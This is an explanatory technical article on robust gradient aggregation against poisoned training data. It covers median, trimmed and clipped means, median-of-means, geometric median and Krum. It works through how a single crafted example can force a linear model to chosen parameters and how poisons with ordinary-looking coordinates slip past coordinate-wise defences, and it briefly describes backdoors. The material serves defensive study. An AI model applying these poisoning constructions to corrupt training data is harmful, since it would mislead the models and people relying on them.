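# Robust aggregation against poisoned training examples: how far the influence of each example can be bounded

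## How a training example acts on a model, and what it means to bound its influence

Robust aggregation is a family of methods for training machine-learning models on data that may include malicious examples. Ordinary training calculates, for each example, how the model's parameters (the adjustable numbers that determine its behaviour) would have to change to reduce the error on that example, then moves the parameters by the average of those changes. A single example can shift this average by any amount if its change is large enough. Robust methods replace the average with another rule, such as a median, a mean that leaves out extreme values, or a mean taken after shortening any vector of changes that exceeds a maximum length. These rules limit how far a few bad examples can shift the result.

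Statisticians developed these rules in the 1960s and 1970s for measurements with gross errors. Since about 2017, a large literature has applied them to machine learning, at first mostly against faulty or hostile computers in a network. An attacker can supply hostile data more easily than a hostile computer, because many models learn from web pages and user activity. *An Equivalence Between Data Poisoning and Byzantine Gradient Attacks* (Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2022) cites Facebook's report that it removed around 6 billion fake accounts in 2019.

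### Training by averaged gradients

A loss is a number that measures how wrong the model is on an example. Its gradient lists, for each parameter, how fast the loss rises as that parameter grows, so a small step against the gradient lowers the loss. Gradient descent repeats one operation many times. The computer draws a batch of n examples, computes the gradient of each (the per-example gradients g₁, …, gₙ) and updates the parameters θ:

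new θ = θ − γ · (g₁ + … + gₙ) / n

Here γ is the learning rate, a small number that sets the step length. The aggregator is the rule that combines the n gradients into one vector, in this case by taking their mean. A training example affects the model only through its gradient, and only in steps whose batch contains it.

The simplest useful case is a model with one parameter, a slope a, that predicts y as a·x. With the loss ½(ax − y)², the gradient of an example is (ax − y)·x. If there are three training examples, all with x = 1 and y = 2, each has gradient a − 2, so training converges to a = 2, where the gradient is zero.

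### One poison against the mean

A poison is an example that an adversary has chosen. All other examples, including noisy ones, count as honest. Suppose first that the adversary can send any vector as a "gradient", even if no example produces it. *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2017) proves that the adversary can then make the mean of n gradients equal any vector U by sending n·U minus the sum of the other gradients. For example, if three honest gradients are each −2, the adversary can make the mean 100 by sending 406. The adversary can control any other weighted sum in the same way, as long as the vector it sends has a nonzero weight.

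An adversary who controls only a training example cannot send 406 directly, because some pair (x, y) has to produce it. But in linear regression, for any parameters α and any vector g, there is an example whose gradient at α is exactly g. *The poison of dimensionality* (Hoang, 2024) uses this result, the gradient inversion lemma, as a starting point. One such example is x = g with the label y = αᵀg − 1. The model's prediction, αᵀg, exceeds the label by 1, so the gradient (αᵀx − y)·x equals g.

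Full control of the model follows. The adversary picks target parameters, adds up the honest gradients at that target, and inserts the one example whose gradient there is minus the sum. The total is now zero at the target, and because the squared loss is convex (bowl-shaped), a point where the gradient vanishes is a minimum. (Hoang's printed proof takes minus the average of the honest gradients. It has to be the sum, but the result stands.)

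Suppose the adversary wants a slope of −5. Each honest gradient there is (−5 − 2)·1 = −7, and the three add up to −21, so g must be 21 to cancel them. The poison is therefore (21, −5·21 − 1), or (21, −106). The least-squares slope is the sum of the products xy divided by the sum of the squares x², which gives (6 − 2226)/(3 + 441) = −2220/444 = −5. Starting from a slope of 0, with γ = 0.01 and all four examples in the batch, gradient descent reaches −5.55 after one step and −4.94 after two. More honest data would not help, because the adversary could use a larger x. Against a million honest copies, it would use x = 7,000,000.

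The attack's need for that enormous x is also its weakness. Real inputs usually have a range (a pixel value runs from 0 to 255), and Hoang notes that bounded inputs rule out gradient inversion. Suppose the training program rejects any example with |x| above 1 or |y| above 2. One added point now gives a slope of (6 + xy)/(3 + x²), and the most damaging choice, (1, −2), lowers the slope from 2 to 1. To reach −5, the adversary needs many points. At that slope, the largest positive gradient a permitted example can have is 0.2, from the point (0.2, −2), so the adversary needs 105 poisoned examples to cancel the total gradient of −21 from the three honest ones.

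The aggregator in both cases is the plain mean, so the claim that "one poison can do anything" applies to the mean with unlimited inputs. Limiting the inputs only partly solves the problem. Even in this toy model, it only bounds the size of a gradient by |a| + 2, which grows with the size of the slope, and in a neural network the size of a gradient depends on the current parameters in much more complicated ways.

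### Four things a bound may concern

A claim that a method "bounds the influence" of a poisoned example is incomplete unless it specifies which quantity is bounded. This may be the aggregated gradient in one step, the final parameters, the average error, or the prediction on one particular input. Robust aggregators act directly on the aggregated gradient. People who use the model mostly care about its errors and predictions, and bounding the gradient does not always bound those.

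A tight bound on each example's influence on the gradient can still allow a large change in the final parameters, because small changes add up over many steps. Suppose an input feature is zero in every honest example, so the honest gradients for the corresponding parameter are all zero. Training clips each gradient, shrinking any longer than 1 to length 1, and then averages them. One poisoned example in each batch of 100 can still move the mean by 0.01 in the same direction every time. With a learning rate of 0.1, the parameter moves by 100 after 100,000 steps, even though every step stays within the bound. Hoang proved a stronger result for linear models with enough parameters. Poisoners can make any parameters they like a resting point of training, even under the clipped mean or the geometric median (the point with the smallest total distance to all the gradients).

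A small change in the parameters can cause a large change in error. If the slope is 2.1 instead of 2, predictions are off by about 0.1 on inputs near 1, but by about 100 on inputs near 1,000. It also matters whether the error is averaged over the training examples or over new data. *Tight Stability Bounds for Robust Distributed Learning* (Boudou, Le Bars and colleagues, 2025) separates the two, because a method can keep the training error low under attack and still do worse on new data.

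A model's average accuracy can hide a successful attack. If the model gets one more input wrong out of 10,000, its accuracy falls by only a hundredth of a percentage point, but the attack has succeeded completely if that input was the one the adversary cared about. Backdoors also escape notice in averages. A backdoor is behaviour that poisoned examples plant in a model and that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger, so tests on ordinary inputs don't reveal it. In *Inverting Gradient Attacks Makes Powerful Data Poisoning*, Bouaziz, El-Mhamdi and Usunier (2024) use the security terms "availability attack" for one that makes the whole model useless and "integrity attack" for one that damages its reliability to some lesser degree.

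Conversely, a guarantee about a model's predictions need not limit its parameters. If two features always have equal values, weights of 1 and 1 give the same predictions as weights of 1,001 and −999.

### Breakdown point, influence function, sensitivity

Most of the vocabulary for measuring influence comes from statistics. In a 1964 paper on robust estimation, Peter Huber considered samples in which a given fraction of the values comes from an unknown contaminating source, and looked for the estimator with the best worst-case performance. Frank Hampel (1992), in *Introduction to Huber (1964) Robust Estimation of a Location Parameter*, calls it the founding paper of the "stability theory of statistical procedures". Hampel himself added the breakdown point and the influence function, in work that began with his 1968 doctoral thesis.

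*Breakdown and Groups* (Davies and Gather, 2005) defines the breakdown point of an estimator as the smallest fraction of the values in a sample that must be altered to make the change in the estimate unbounded. For a sample of n values, it is 1/n for the mean and about 1/2 for the median. No estimator of a central value can have a breakdown point above about 1/2 if adding a constant to every value adds the same constant to the estimate.

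The breakdown point only separates finite damage from infinite damage. Davies and Gather give an example in which the least-squares slope, cut off at −n and n, has a breakdown point of 1 because it can never leave that range. The toy regression with limited inputs behaves similarly. Its slope stays finite as long as one honest example remains, so its breakdown point is as high as possible, but adding a single poisoned example halves the slope. Once inputs have limits, the breakdown point is a poor measure of how much harm a few poisoned examples do.

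Hampel's influence function measures small effects instead. It is the rate at which an estimate changes when a tiny amount of extra weight goes to a value z, or, as the abstract of *The Influence Curve and Its Role in Robust Estimation* (1974) puts it, "essentially the first derivative of an estimator". For the mean it equals z minus the mean and so has no limit; for the median it stays bounded however extreme z is. Researchers now use a version of it to trace a language model's output back to its training data. Up to a convention about sign, the influence of a training example z on the loss at a query z′ is

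∇ℓ(z′)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z)

where ∇ℓ is the gradient of the loss and H, the Hessian, is the matrix of second derivatives that describes how the average training loss curves. The aim is to estimate what would happen if z were absent, without training the model again.

An influence function only estimates an example's effect, and for poisons the estimate can be far off. At the honest slope of 2, the poison (21, −106) has a gradient of (42 + 106)·21 = 3,108. The curvature there is 1, so extending the derivative to a fourth example of full weight predicts a shift of −3,108/3 = −1,036. The true shift is −7, because the derivative leaves out the curvature that the poison itself adds. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) explain in *Under the Influence* that the formula also assumes training has reached a true minimum of the loss, which rarely happens with neural networks. They trained GPT-2-type language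 models with and without chosen parts of the data and found that examples with high influence scores were relevant on average, but did not always contain the grammatical pattern or fact in question. Influence functions can therefore be used to look for suspicious examples, but they do not give an upper limit on what an attack can do.

Worst-case sensitivity gives an upper limit on an example's influence. *Calibrating Noise to Sensitivity in Private Data Analysis*, the paper that introduced differential privacy (a guarantee that an output barely depends on any one person's data), describes sensitivity as roughly the most that any single argument of a function can change its output. If every gradient has length at most C, replacing one of n gradients changes their mean by at most 2C/n, whatever the other gradients are. Uniform stability, the measure that Boudou and colleagues use, applies the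 same idea to a whole training algorithm. It is the most that replacing one training example can change the expected loss on any input.

The worst case covers all datasets, not just the one at hand, so it can be very pessimistic. If the limits |x| ≤ 1 and |y| ≤ 2 still hold but the three honest examples are all at (0.01, 2), their slope is 200, and adding (1, −2) drops it to about −1.9. Moving the honest x closer to zero makes the drop arbitrarily large. The least-squares slope therefore has no finite sensitivity even with limited inputs, although a poisoned example can shift the slope of the original three examples by at most 1.

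### Two kinds of attacker, and workers as examples

In data poisoning, the adversary controls only training examples, and the training program computes their gradients correctly. In a Byzantine attack, the adversary can send any gradient, even one that no real example could produce. (The name comes from distributed computing, where a Byzantine fault is one that can make a machine behave arbitrarily.) Every data poisoning attack is also a possible Byzantine attack, so a guarantee against Byzantine attacks also covers data poisoning. But a Byzantine attack that works in an experiment may not be achievable by data poisoning, because it may need gradients that no example has.

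The gradients a poisoner can produce depend on the data. Bouaziz and colleagues point out that a 32 by 32 pixel colour image consists of 3,072 numbers, far fewer than the parameters of a typical network, so the gradients that such images can produce fill only part of the gradient space. A Byzantine attacker can also look at the honest gradients and choose a new vector at every step, whereas a poisoner usually has to choose an example before training starts and can't adjust it as the model changes. For example, the point (21, −106) gives the intended gradient of 21 when the model's slope is −5, but a gradient of 3,108 when the slope is 2.

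Theoretical results differ on whether the distinction matters. Farhadkhani and colleagues proved the two threats equivalent for convex losses, in a setting where each user trains a personal model alongside a shared one. For another class of losses, Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2024) showed in *On the Relevance of Byzantine Robust Optimization Against Data Poisoning* that the best achievable guarantees on average loss are essentially the same under both. Boudou and colleagues then found that guarantees on the error on new data are strictly worse under Byzantine attack than under data poisoning.

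Most of these theorems are stated for workers rather than individual examples. There are n workers, which are computers that each hold some data and send gradients to a central server, and f of them may be bad, with f nearly always below n/2. The theorems apply to individual examples if each worker holds exactly one. Then n is the number of examples in the batch and f is the number of poisoned ones. Bouaziz and colleagues similarly use the term "gradient generation unit", which can mean a data point, a machine or a user account.

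The algebra of a single step is the same for individual examples as for workers, but per-example gradients differ more from one another. A worker can average the gradients of 100 examples, which makes the random deviation of its message a tenth as large as that of a single example's gradient. The bounds for robust aggregators generally loosen as this spread grows. The number of bad inputs, f, is also harder to know in advance. A set of bad workers can stay fixed throughout training, whereas random batches of 100 from a dataset with 1% poisons contain one poison on average and four or more in roughly one batch out of 54. Over thousands of steps, some batches will therefore exceed the limit of a rule built to withstand three poisons per batch.

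## Theorems for single numbers: the median, the trimmed mean and the clipped mean

If a model has one parameter, every gradient is a single number, and simple arithmetic gives the exact effect of a poisoned example. The bounds for gradients with more than one coordinate build on this case, and some aggregators for vectors treat each coordinate as a separate list of numbers.

The honest values in the main example are the whole numbers from 1 to 9. Their mean is 5, and each of the three robust rules below also gives 5. An adversary then adds one poisoned value p, which can be any size, for a total of ten values.

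### One poison among nine honest values

The median is the middle value of a sorted list, or the average of the two middle values if the list has an even length. The k-trimmed mean drops the k smallest and k largest values and averages the rest. The clipped mean lowers every value above a limit C to C, raises every value below −C to −C, and averages the results. The example uses k = 1 (the once-trimmed mean) and C = 10.

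| Rule | Result if p = −1,000,000 | Result if p = 5 | Result if p = 1,000,000 | Breakdown point for ten values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | −99,995.5 | 5 | 100,004.5 | 1/10 |
| Median | 4.5 | 5 | 5.5 | 5/10 |
| Once-trimmed mean | 4.5 | 5 | 5.5 | 2/10 |
| Mean clipped at 10 | 3.5 | 5 | 5.5 | 1 (it never leaves the range −10 to 10) |

Under all four rules, raising one input never lowers the result, so the largest shifts occur when p is very low or very high. The mean is (45 + p)/10, so p can shift it by any amount.

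Adding one poisoned value p changes the rank of any honest value by at most one, which limits how far the median can move. Suppose the three middle honest values are 4, 5 and 6, so the median is 5. With p added, the median is the average of the two middle values, so it rises to 5.5 if p is 6 or more and falls to 4.5 if p is 4 or less. In general, one poisoned value moves the median of an odd number of honest values by at most half the distance to the next honest value in that direction.

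If p is the largest value, the once-trimmed mean drops p and 1, which leaves 2 to 9, with a mean of 5.5. If p is the smallest, it drops p and 9, which leaves 1 to 8, with a mean of 4.5. If p lies between 1 and 9, it stays in and has a weight of one eighth in the mean. With n honest values, the highest and lowest possible means differ by the range of the honest values divided by n − 1, here 8/8 = 1.

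Clipping limits the poisoned value to between −10 and 10, so the clipped mean lies between (45 − 10)/10 = 3.5 and (45 + 10)/10 = 5.5.

A poisoned value can do all this damage while looking ordinary. A 9 moves the once-trimmed mean to 5.5, exactly as far as a million does, and a 6 moves the median as far as any larger value would. Both numbers also occur among the honest values, so a filter for implausible inputs would not remove them.

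The bounds for the median and the trimmed mean depend on the honest data and can be weak. If the honest values are five 0s and four 100s, the median is 0, but adding one poisoned value of 100 or more moves it to 50. If the 100s were millions, a poisoned value of a million or more would move it to 500,000. The median therefore has no finite worst-case sensitivity, despite its high breakdown point. The clipped mean has a finite worst-case sensitivity of 2C/n, as given in the previous section. Privacy methods need such a bound, so they clip before adding noise.

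### More poisons, and the limit of one half

A k-trimmed mean withstands k poisoned values but not k + 1. Oliveira, Orenstein and Rico (2025), in *Finite-sample properties of the trimmed mean*, prove the first part by counting ranks. Suppose the adversary changes b ≤ k of the n values. At least i + b of the original values are no larger than the original value of rank i + b. The adversary changed at most b of these, so at least i values in the new list are no larger than that original value. The new value of rank i therefore cannot exceed the original value of rank i + b. By the same argument, it cannot be less than the original value of rank i − b.

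Averaging over the ranks that trimming keeps shows that the poisoned trimmed mean lies between two lopsided trimmed means of the original data. One drops k − b values at the bottom and k + b at the top, and the other does the reverse. If the adversary instead plants k + 1 huge values, trimming removes only k of them, and the remaining one can move the average arbitrarily far. The breakdown point is therefore (k + 1)/n.

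The MIT lecture notes *Robustness, breakdown points, and 1-dimensional location M-estimators* (2003) give a short proof that a rule whose result shifts along with the data can withstand changes to at most about half the values. Suppose there are ten values, and a list contains five of them unchanged and the other five with a million added to each. An adversary who can change half the values could have made this list from the original ten, or from a copy with a million added to all ten. A rule that resists such an adversary would have to put the centre both close to the original values and about a million higher, which is impossible.

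This argument does not apply to the clipped mean, because shifting every value by the same amount need not shift the clipped mean by that amount. If the honest values are 101 to 109, clipping at 10 turns all of them into 10, so the result is 10 instead of 105. *Robust machine learning by median-of-means* (2017) points out that a rule that always gives the same answer also has a breakdown point of 1.

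### Choosing the limit for a clipped mean

In the main example, a poison can lower the clipped mean by 1.5 but raise it by only 0.5, because the permitted range, −10 to 10, is centred on zero while the honest mean is 5. After clipping, a poison can be up to 15 below the honest mean but only 5 above it, and it counts for a tenth of the average of ten values. For n honest values with mean m, all within the clipping limits ±C, the shift lies between −(C + m)/(n + 1) and (C − m)/(n + 1).

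A lower limit reduces how far a poisoned value can move the mean, but it also distorts the honest values. At C = 3, the honest values become 1, 2 and seven 3s, and their mean falls from 5 to 2.67 before any attack. At C = 1,000, a single poisoned value can put the result anywhere from −95.5 to 104.5. The training program can't simply use the largest absolute value in the data as the limit, because a large poisoned value would then raise the limit to its own size and nothing would be clipped. The limit has to be fixed in advance or calculated with a robust method.

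The best limit C for the clipped mean depends on the fraction ε of values the adversary replaces and on s, the root mean square of the honest values (their typical distance from zero). The replacements move the clipped mean by at most 2Cε. Clipping the honest values adds an error of at most s²/(4C), because |x| − C is never more than x²/(4C). The sum of these two bounds is smallest at C = s/√(8ε), where it equals s√(2ε). With 1% poisons, this limit is about 3.5s and the error is at most about 0.14s.

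The right limit thus depends on the fraction of poisoned values and the typical size of honest ones, and the person who sets it may know neither. The error also grows as the honest values get farther from zero, even if they hardly differ from one another. For the values 101 to 109, s is about 105 but the standard deviation is only 2.6, so the bound is about 40 times looser than for the same values centred on zero. Gradients suit clipping better than most measurements because their mean approaches zero as training converges.

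### Error when an adversary controls a fraction of the sample

So far, we have compared estimates with the mean of the honest values in the sample. Statisticians usually want to know how far an estimate is from the true mean of the distribution that produced those values, and they assume a powerful adversary. In *Minimax Rates for Robust Gaussian Mean Estimation Near the Breakdown Point* (2026), for example, the adversary knows the true mean, the honest sample and the estimator, and then replaces any values it chooses, up to just under half of the sample. It can therefore remove honest values as well as insert poisoned ones.

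Lugosi and Mendelson (2019), in *Robust multivariate mean estimation*, proved what a version of the trimmed mean achieves against such an adversary. If the honest distribution has standard deviation σ, then with probability at least 1 − δ the error is at most

c · σ · (√ε + √(log(1/δ)/n))

where c is a constant. The second term is ordinary chance error and shrinks as the sample grows. The first term stays, however much data there is. With 1% poisons, √ε is 0.1. The standard error of a clean mean, σ/√n, falls to 0.1σ at n = 100, so beyond a few hundred values more data hardly improves the guarantee.

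If extreme honest values are at least as rare as in a Gaussian (normal) distribution, the factor √ε in the error bound improves to ε√(log(1/ε)). At ε = 1%, this lowers the factor from 0.1 to 0.021.

Unlike the classical trimmed mean, the estimator in this theorem uses half of the sample to estimate a low and a high quantile, then clips the other half at those two points and averages the clipped values. It is a clipped mean whose range comes from the data and need not be centred on zero. The user must still supply δ and the fraction of poisons, or an upper limit on that fraction. The constants are also large. For 1% poisons and unlimited data, the explicit version of the theorem only guarantees an error below 2.8σ, which is almost useless in practice.

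Oliveira and colleagues later proved the same rates for the ordinary trimmed mean, with k equal to the number of poisons plus log(4/δ), rounded up. For 1,000 values, 10 poisons and 99% confidence, this means dropping 16 values at each end. Their theorem also covers distributions with infinite variance, for which the error is larger but still the best possible up to a constant factor.

Two steps of the proof give a more useful figure for large samples. If k equals the number of poisons, the result lies between the mean of the honest values without their top fraction 2ε and the mean without their bottom fraction 2ε. Removing a fraction ξ of a distribution moves its mean by at most σ√ξ/(1 − ξ). With 1% poisons, ξ = 2ε = 0.02, so the error is at most 0.144σ.

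For Gaussian data, the worst case can be calculated exactly. The adversary replaces the top 1% of the values with very low ones. Trimming 1% at each end removes the poisoned values and the next-highest 1% of the honest values, so the top 2% are missing and the mean falls by 0.049σ. The median's error is smaller, at 0.025σ, because changing 1% of the values can move it only to the 49th or 51st percentile of the honest distribution. For small ε, the median's error is √(2π)·εσ, or about 2.5εσ, as the University of Washington's *Lecture 1* (2025) also derives.

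The median has two drawbacks. On clean Gaussian data, it needs about 57% more values than the mean to reach the same precision. It also estimates the mean well only if the distribution is roughly symmetric. On skewed data, it is wrong even without an adversary, and a larger sample does not remove the error.

### Why no rule can do much better

The proof of the lower bound again relies on data that could have come from either of two sources. In the University of Washington's *Lecture 2* (2025), source A always produces 0, while source B produces 0 with probability 1 − ε and σ/√ε with probability ε. Neither has a standard deviation above σ, and their means are 0 and σ√ε. If the data come from A, an adversary can replace a fraction ε of the values with σ/√ε, and the sample then looks exactly like an honest one from B. Any estimate is therefore wrong by at least σ√ε/2, half the gap between the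 means, for one of the two sources.

When 1% of the examples are poisoned, this is 0.05σ. The trimmed mean's limit of 0.144σ is less than three times as large, so a better aggregator could lower that limit by at most a factor of three in this setting.

The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same event. The textbook chapter *Introduction to Robust Statistics* shows that if this distance is at most 2ε, an adversary who controls a fraction ε of the samples can make samples from either distribution look like samples from an equal mixture of the two. Two Gaussians whose means are a small distance tσ apart have a total variation distance of about t/√(2π). The adversary can therefore make them indistinguishable when their means are up to about 2√(2π)·εσ apart, and any estimator must then be wrong by at least half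 of that distance, about 2.5εσ, in one of the two cases. The median has the same worst-case error, so for large Gaussian samples with few poisoned examples, no estimator can do much better than the median in the worst case.

Lugosi and Mendelson derive their lower bound from an attack that lowers every value above a high quantile to that quantile. The result could be an honest sample from a distribution with a shorter tail, so the data don't reveal the attack. They find that no attack on their estimator does much more harm than this one, or than leaving the data alone when the sample is so small that chance error dominates. Once an aggregator handles extreme values, which are usually seen as the danger in poisoning, the main remaining risk is that the adversary removes honest information from the tails.

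### The loss of rare honest signals

Suppose that of 100 honest values, 95 are 0 and five are 20. The mean is 1 and the median is 0. The 5% trimmed mean drops five 0s and all five 20s, so it is also 0. The mean clipped at 10 is 0.5. Even without an adversary, the median and the trimmed mean remove the 20s' entire contribution to the mean, and clipping halves it.

This sample has the same form as source B, with ε = 5%. Suppose a rule guarantees a result within distance B of 0 when the data are 95 zeros and any five poisons. The poisons could have the same values as the other five examples in this honest sample, so the guarantee applies here too, and the rule misses the true mean by at least 1 − B. Any protection against five poisons therefore also limits how much five honest examples can contribute.

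In training, the five values could come from the only examples in a batch written in a rare language. The mean would move the parameter a little to fit these examples, but the median would leave it unchanged. Collecting more data in the same proportions would not change this.

*Introduction to Robust Statistics* states the trade-off as a general theorem. Let η be the most that the mean of the honest distribution can change when a fraction 2ε of it is removed. With enough data, a trimmed mean that drops slightly more than a fraction ε at each end has an error of at most about η. No rule can guarantee an error below η/2. In the example, removing the 20s changes the mean by 1, so the trimmed mean can be wrong by 1 and no rule can guarantee an error below 0.5. Robust averaging therefore works well only if no small part of the honest data has a large effect on the mean.

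Without any such condition, the error can be arbitrarily large. *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics* (Diakonikolas and Kane, 2019) describes distributions in which one value x has probability ε, no other value repeats, and the mean is also x. With clean data, one can find the mean by sampling until a value appears twice. An adversary who can replace a fraction ε of the sample can remove every copy of x, and the remaining data then don't reveal the mean.

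### Median-of-means

Median-of-means is a compromise between the mean and the median. It splits the values at random into blocks of equal size, averages each block and takes the median of the averages. With a single block it is the mean, and with one value per block it is the median. A poison can shift the average of its own block by any amount, but it doesn't affect the other blocks. *Generalization Bounds in the Presence of Outliers* (2020) therefore recommends at least twice as many blocks as poisons, so that at least half the blocks are clean.

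When the values 1 to 9 and one poisoned value p are split at random into five pairs, the median of the pair means depends on the pairing. If the pairs are (1, 9), (2, 8), (3, 7), (4, 6) and (5, p), the result is 5 whatever p is. If they are (1, 2), (3, 4), (5, p), (6, 7) and (8, 9), p can move the result anywhere from 3.5 to 6.5. Grouping also lowers the breakdown point, because one bad value in each of a majority of blocks is enough to break the estimate, as *K-bMOM* (2020) notes. Three poisoned values in different pairs can therefore push the result anywhere, whereas the median of all ten values withstands four.

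Averaging values in blocks of m divides the standard deviation by √m, but a fraction ε of poisons can spoil a fraction of up to mε of the blocks. If we know only that the variance is finite, the two effects cancel, since √(mε) · σ/√m = σ√ε. De Juan and Mazuelas (2025), in *On the Optimality of the Median-of-Means Estimator under Adversarial Contamination*, proved that median-of-means reaches this rate, the best possible for such data. For Gaussian data, grouping raises the error from about εσ to about √m · εσ, because the error of the median grows in proportion to the fraction of bad inputs.

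Grouping helps most with skewed data, because block averages are more symmetric than single values and their median is closer to the mean. For data with thin tails, the error from skewness falls roughly as σ/m, where m is the block size, while the error an adversary can cause grows as √m · εσ. The two are equal when m is ε^(−2/3), and the error is then about ε^(2/3)σ. De Juan and Mazuelas proved that no choice of block size does better for all distributions with exponentially thin tails.

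The trimmed mean has an error of order ε·log(1/ε)·σ on the same distributions. At 1% poisons, the two expressions are equal, at 0.046σ before constants. At one poison in 10,000 examples, the trimmed mean's is less than half as large. The trimmed mean also adapts to the data without retuning, whereas median-of-means with a number of blocks chosen for heavy tails has an error near σ√ε even on Gaussian data.

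Median-of-means can preserve a rare signal, but only by tolerating fewer poisoned values. If the 95 zeros and five 20s are split at random into five blocks of 20, the result is exactly 1, the true mean, about 92% of the time. But five blocks withstand only two poisoned values. Withstanding five requires 11 blocks, for instance of nine values each, with one value left over. The five 20s then fall in at most five blocks, so at least six blocks average 0 and the result is always 0.

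## Theorems for gradient vectors: robust averages in many dimensions

In a large model, a gradient has millions or billions of coordinates. The simplest way to combine such gradients robustly is to apply a rule for single numbers, such as the median, to each coordinate separately. This limits the error in each coordinate, but small errors across many coordinates can add up to a large one. An adversary can exploit this without using an unusual value in any coordinate.

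### Poisons with ordinary coordinates

Suppose there are 10,000 gradients with 100 coordinates each. In the 9,900 honest ones, every coordinate is drawn independently from a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The other 100 are poisons, all equal to (1, 1, …, 1). No single coordinate identifies a poison, since almost a third of the honest values lie farther than 1 from zero. A poison's length doesn't identify it either, because it is √100 = 10, about the same as the length of a typical honest gradient.

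The poisons stand out only along the diagonal, the direction in which all coordinates grow equally. A vector's component in that direction is the sum of its coordinates divided by 10. This component has a standard deviation of 1 across honest gradients, but its value for each poison is 10. The poisons therefore move the mean by 1% of 10, or 0.1, along the diagonal, which is ten times the mean's sampling noise in that direction.

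Coordinate-wise rules don't help here. The median of each coordinate moves by 0.0127, which gives a total shift of 0.127 across 100 coordinates, slightly worse than the mean. A trimmed mean that drops 1% of the values at each end of every coordinate shifts by 0.102 in total. These total shifts grow with the square root of the number of coordinates, d, so with a million coordinates and the same fraction of poisons, they would all be 100 times as large.

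In *Quantum Entropy Scoring for Fast Robust Mean Estimation and Improved Outlier Detection*, Dong, Hopkins and Li (2019) point out that finding such a direction may require examining the whole dataset. Comparing a few vectors at a time will not reveal it, because even honest vectors lie far apart in high dimensions.

### The yardstick: (f, κ)-robustness

To compare rules, Allouah, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *Fixing by Mixing*, introduced a criterion called (f, κ)-robustness. An aggregator F has this property if, for any n vectors and any choice S of n − f of them,

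‖F(g₁, …, gₙ) − m‖² ≤ κ · V

Here m is the mean of the vectors in S, and V is their average squared distance from m. The inequality has to hold for every S because the honest vectors aren't labeled. It involves no probability and no assumption about where the vectors come from. The inequality allows an error of at most √κ times √V, the honest vectors' total standard deviation.

V is the sum of the variances of all coordinates, so it grows with the dimension. In the example it is 100, although the honest vectors have a variance of only 1 in any one direction. *On the Privacy-Robustness-Utility Trilemma in Distributed Learning* (Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2023) therefore uses a stricter criterion, which replaces V with the largest variance along any single direction (the largest eigenvalue of the covariance matrix). V can be up to d times as large as this variance, so a rule with coefficient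 κ under the looser criterion may have a coefficient as large as dκ under the stricter one.

No rule can have a κ below f/(n − 2f) under either criterion. The proof in *Fixing by Mixing* follows the same pattern as the previous section's example of a rare honest signal. If n − f of the inputs are 0 and f are 1, the rule must output exactly 0, because the ones may be poisons, in which case the honest inputs have no spread. But if the ones are honest and the poisons are among the zeros, the rule still outputs 0 while the honest mean is f/(n − f). Dividing the squared error by the honest variance gives f/(n − 2f).

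### Coordinate-wise median and trimmed mean

The coordinate-wise trimmed mean drops the f largest and f smallest values in each coordinate to withstand f poisoned gradients. Like the coordinate-wise median, it tolerates any f below n/2. The median takes time proportional to nd, while the trimmed mean takes time proportional to nd·log n because it sorts the values.

Allouah and colleagues proved that the trimmed mean has κ = 6f/(n − 2f) · (1 + f/(n − 2f)), about six times the lower bound when f is small. The proof handles one coordinate and then adds up the squared errors and the variances over all coordinates, so κ doesn't depend on d. But V is the sum of those variances, so for a fixed variance in each direction, the guaranteed error still grows with √d.

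For the median, κ is 4(1 + f/(n − 2f))², which stays near 4 even when there are few poisons. The median cannot have a small κ because a single poison can move it a long way when the honest values form two groups, as the previous section showed. With 500 honest values at −1 and 500 at 1, one poison at 1 makes the median 1, which is one standard deviation from the honest mean.

The median does better if the honest values cluster around their centre, and this is the kind of assumption that Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, make. They consider n workers that each average the gradients of b examples. Their theorem for the median requires that the gradients aren't too skewed and that

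ε + √(d · log(…)/((1 − ε)n)) + 0.4748·S/√b < 1/2

where ε is the fraction of bad workers and S is the average cubed distance from the mean in a coordinate, divided by the cube of the standard deviation. For Gaussian gradients S is about 1.6. With one example per worker, the last term alone is then 0.76, so the theorem doesn't cover individual Gaussian examples. The middle term is also demanding, because the number of workers has to exceed 4d times a logarithm. For a model with a million parameters, that means millions of workers.

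Their theorem for the trimmed mean does hold with one example per worker. But it assumes that large values are exponentially rare in every coordinate, and the user must supply an upper limit on the fraction of bad workers.

If we assume only that the honest gradients have limited variance in every direction, neither rule can do well in the worst case. The 2022 paper *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Optimal Statistical Rates and Privacy Guarantees* puts their unavoidable error at order σ√(εd), where σ is the largest standard deviation in any direction. The best possible error is of order σ√ε. With 1% poisons (ε = 0.01) and a million parameters (d = 10⁶), these errors are 100σ and 0.1σ, ignoring constant factors.

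### The geometric median

No formula gives the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the vectors, so a program approximates it by repeatedly improving an estimate. *Fixing by Mixing* lists a running time of order nd + d/δ² for precision δ.

If f is below n/2, f poisons can't move the geometric median far from the honest mean. Moving a point a distance r away from the honest mean brings it closer to each poison by at most r, and takes it farther from each honest vector by at least r minus twice that vector's distance from the honest mean. The total distance to all the vectors can therefore fall only if r is at most 2(n − f)/(n − 2f) times the honest vectors' average distance from their mean. The resulting κ is the same as for the coordinate-wise median. The two rules coincide for single numbers, so the example with values of −1 and 1 again rules out a small κ.

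On well-behaved data, the geometric median can do much better than this guarantee. In the example with 100 coordinates, the guarantee allows an error of 20, but the geometric median moves by only about 0.1, the same as the mean. If the poisoned vectors were a million times as long, the mean would move by 100,000, while the geometric median would still move by about 0.1, because distant vectors affect it only through their direction.

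### Krum and nearest neighbour mixing

Krum outputs one of the input vectors. Blanchard and colleagues, who introduced it, first considered choosing the vector with the smallest sum of squared distances to all the others, but two colluding attackers can defeat that rule. One sends a vector so distant that it moves the mean of all the vectors far from the honest ones, and the other sends that mean, which the rule then selects.

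For each vector, Krum adds up the squared distances to the n − f − 2 nearest others, ignoring more remote ones, then outputs the vector with the lowest sum. It needs n > 2f + 2 and takes time of order n²(d + log n), since it compares every pair of vectors.

The original theorem guarantees that Krum's output points roughly along the true gradient, but only if that gradient is long enough. With n = 1,000 and f = 1, it has to be about 45 times as long as the total standard deviation of the honest gradients. If the total standard deviation of single-example gradients equals the length of the true gradient, each worker would have to average about 2,000 examples to meet this condition.

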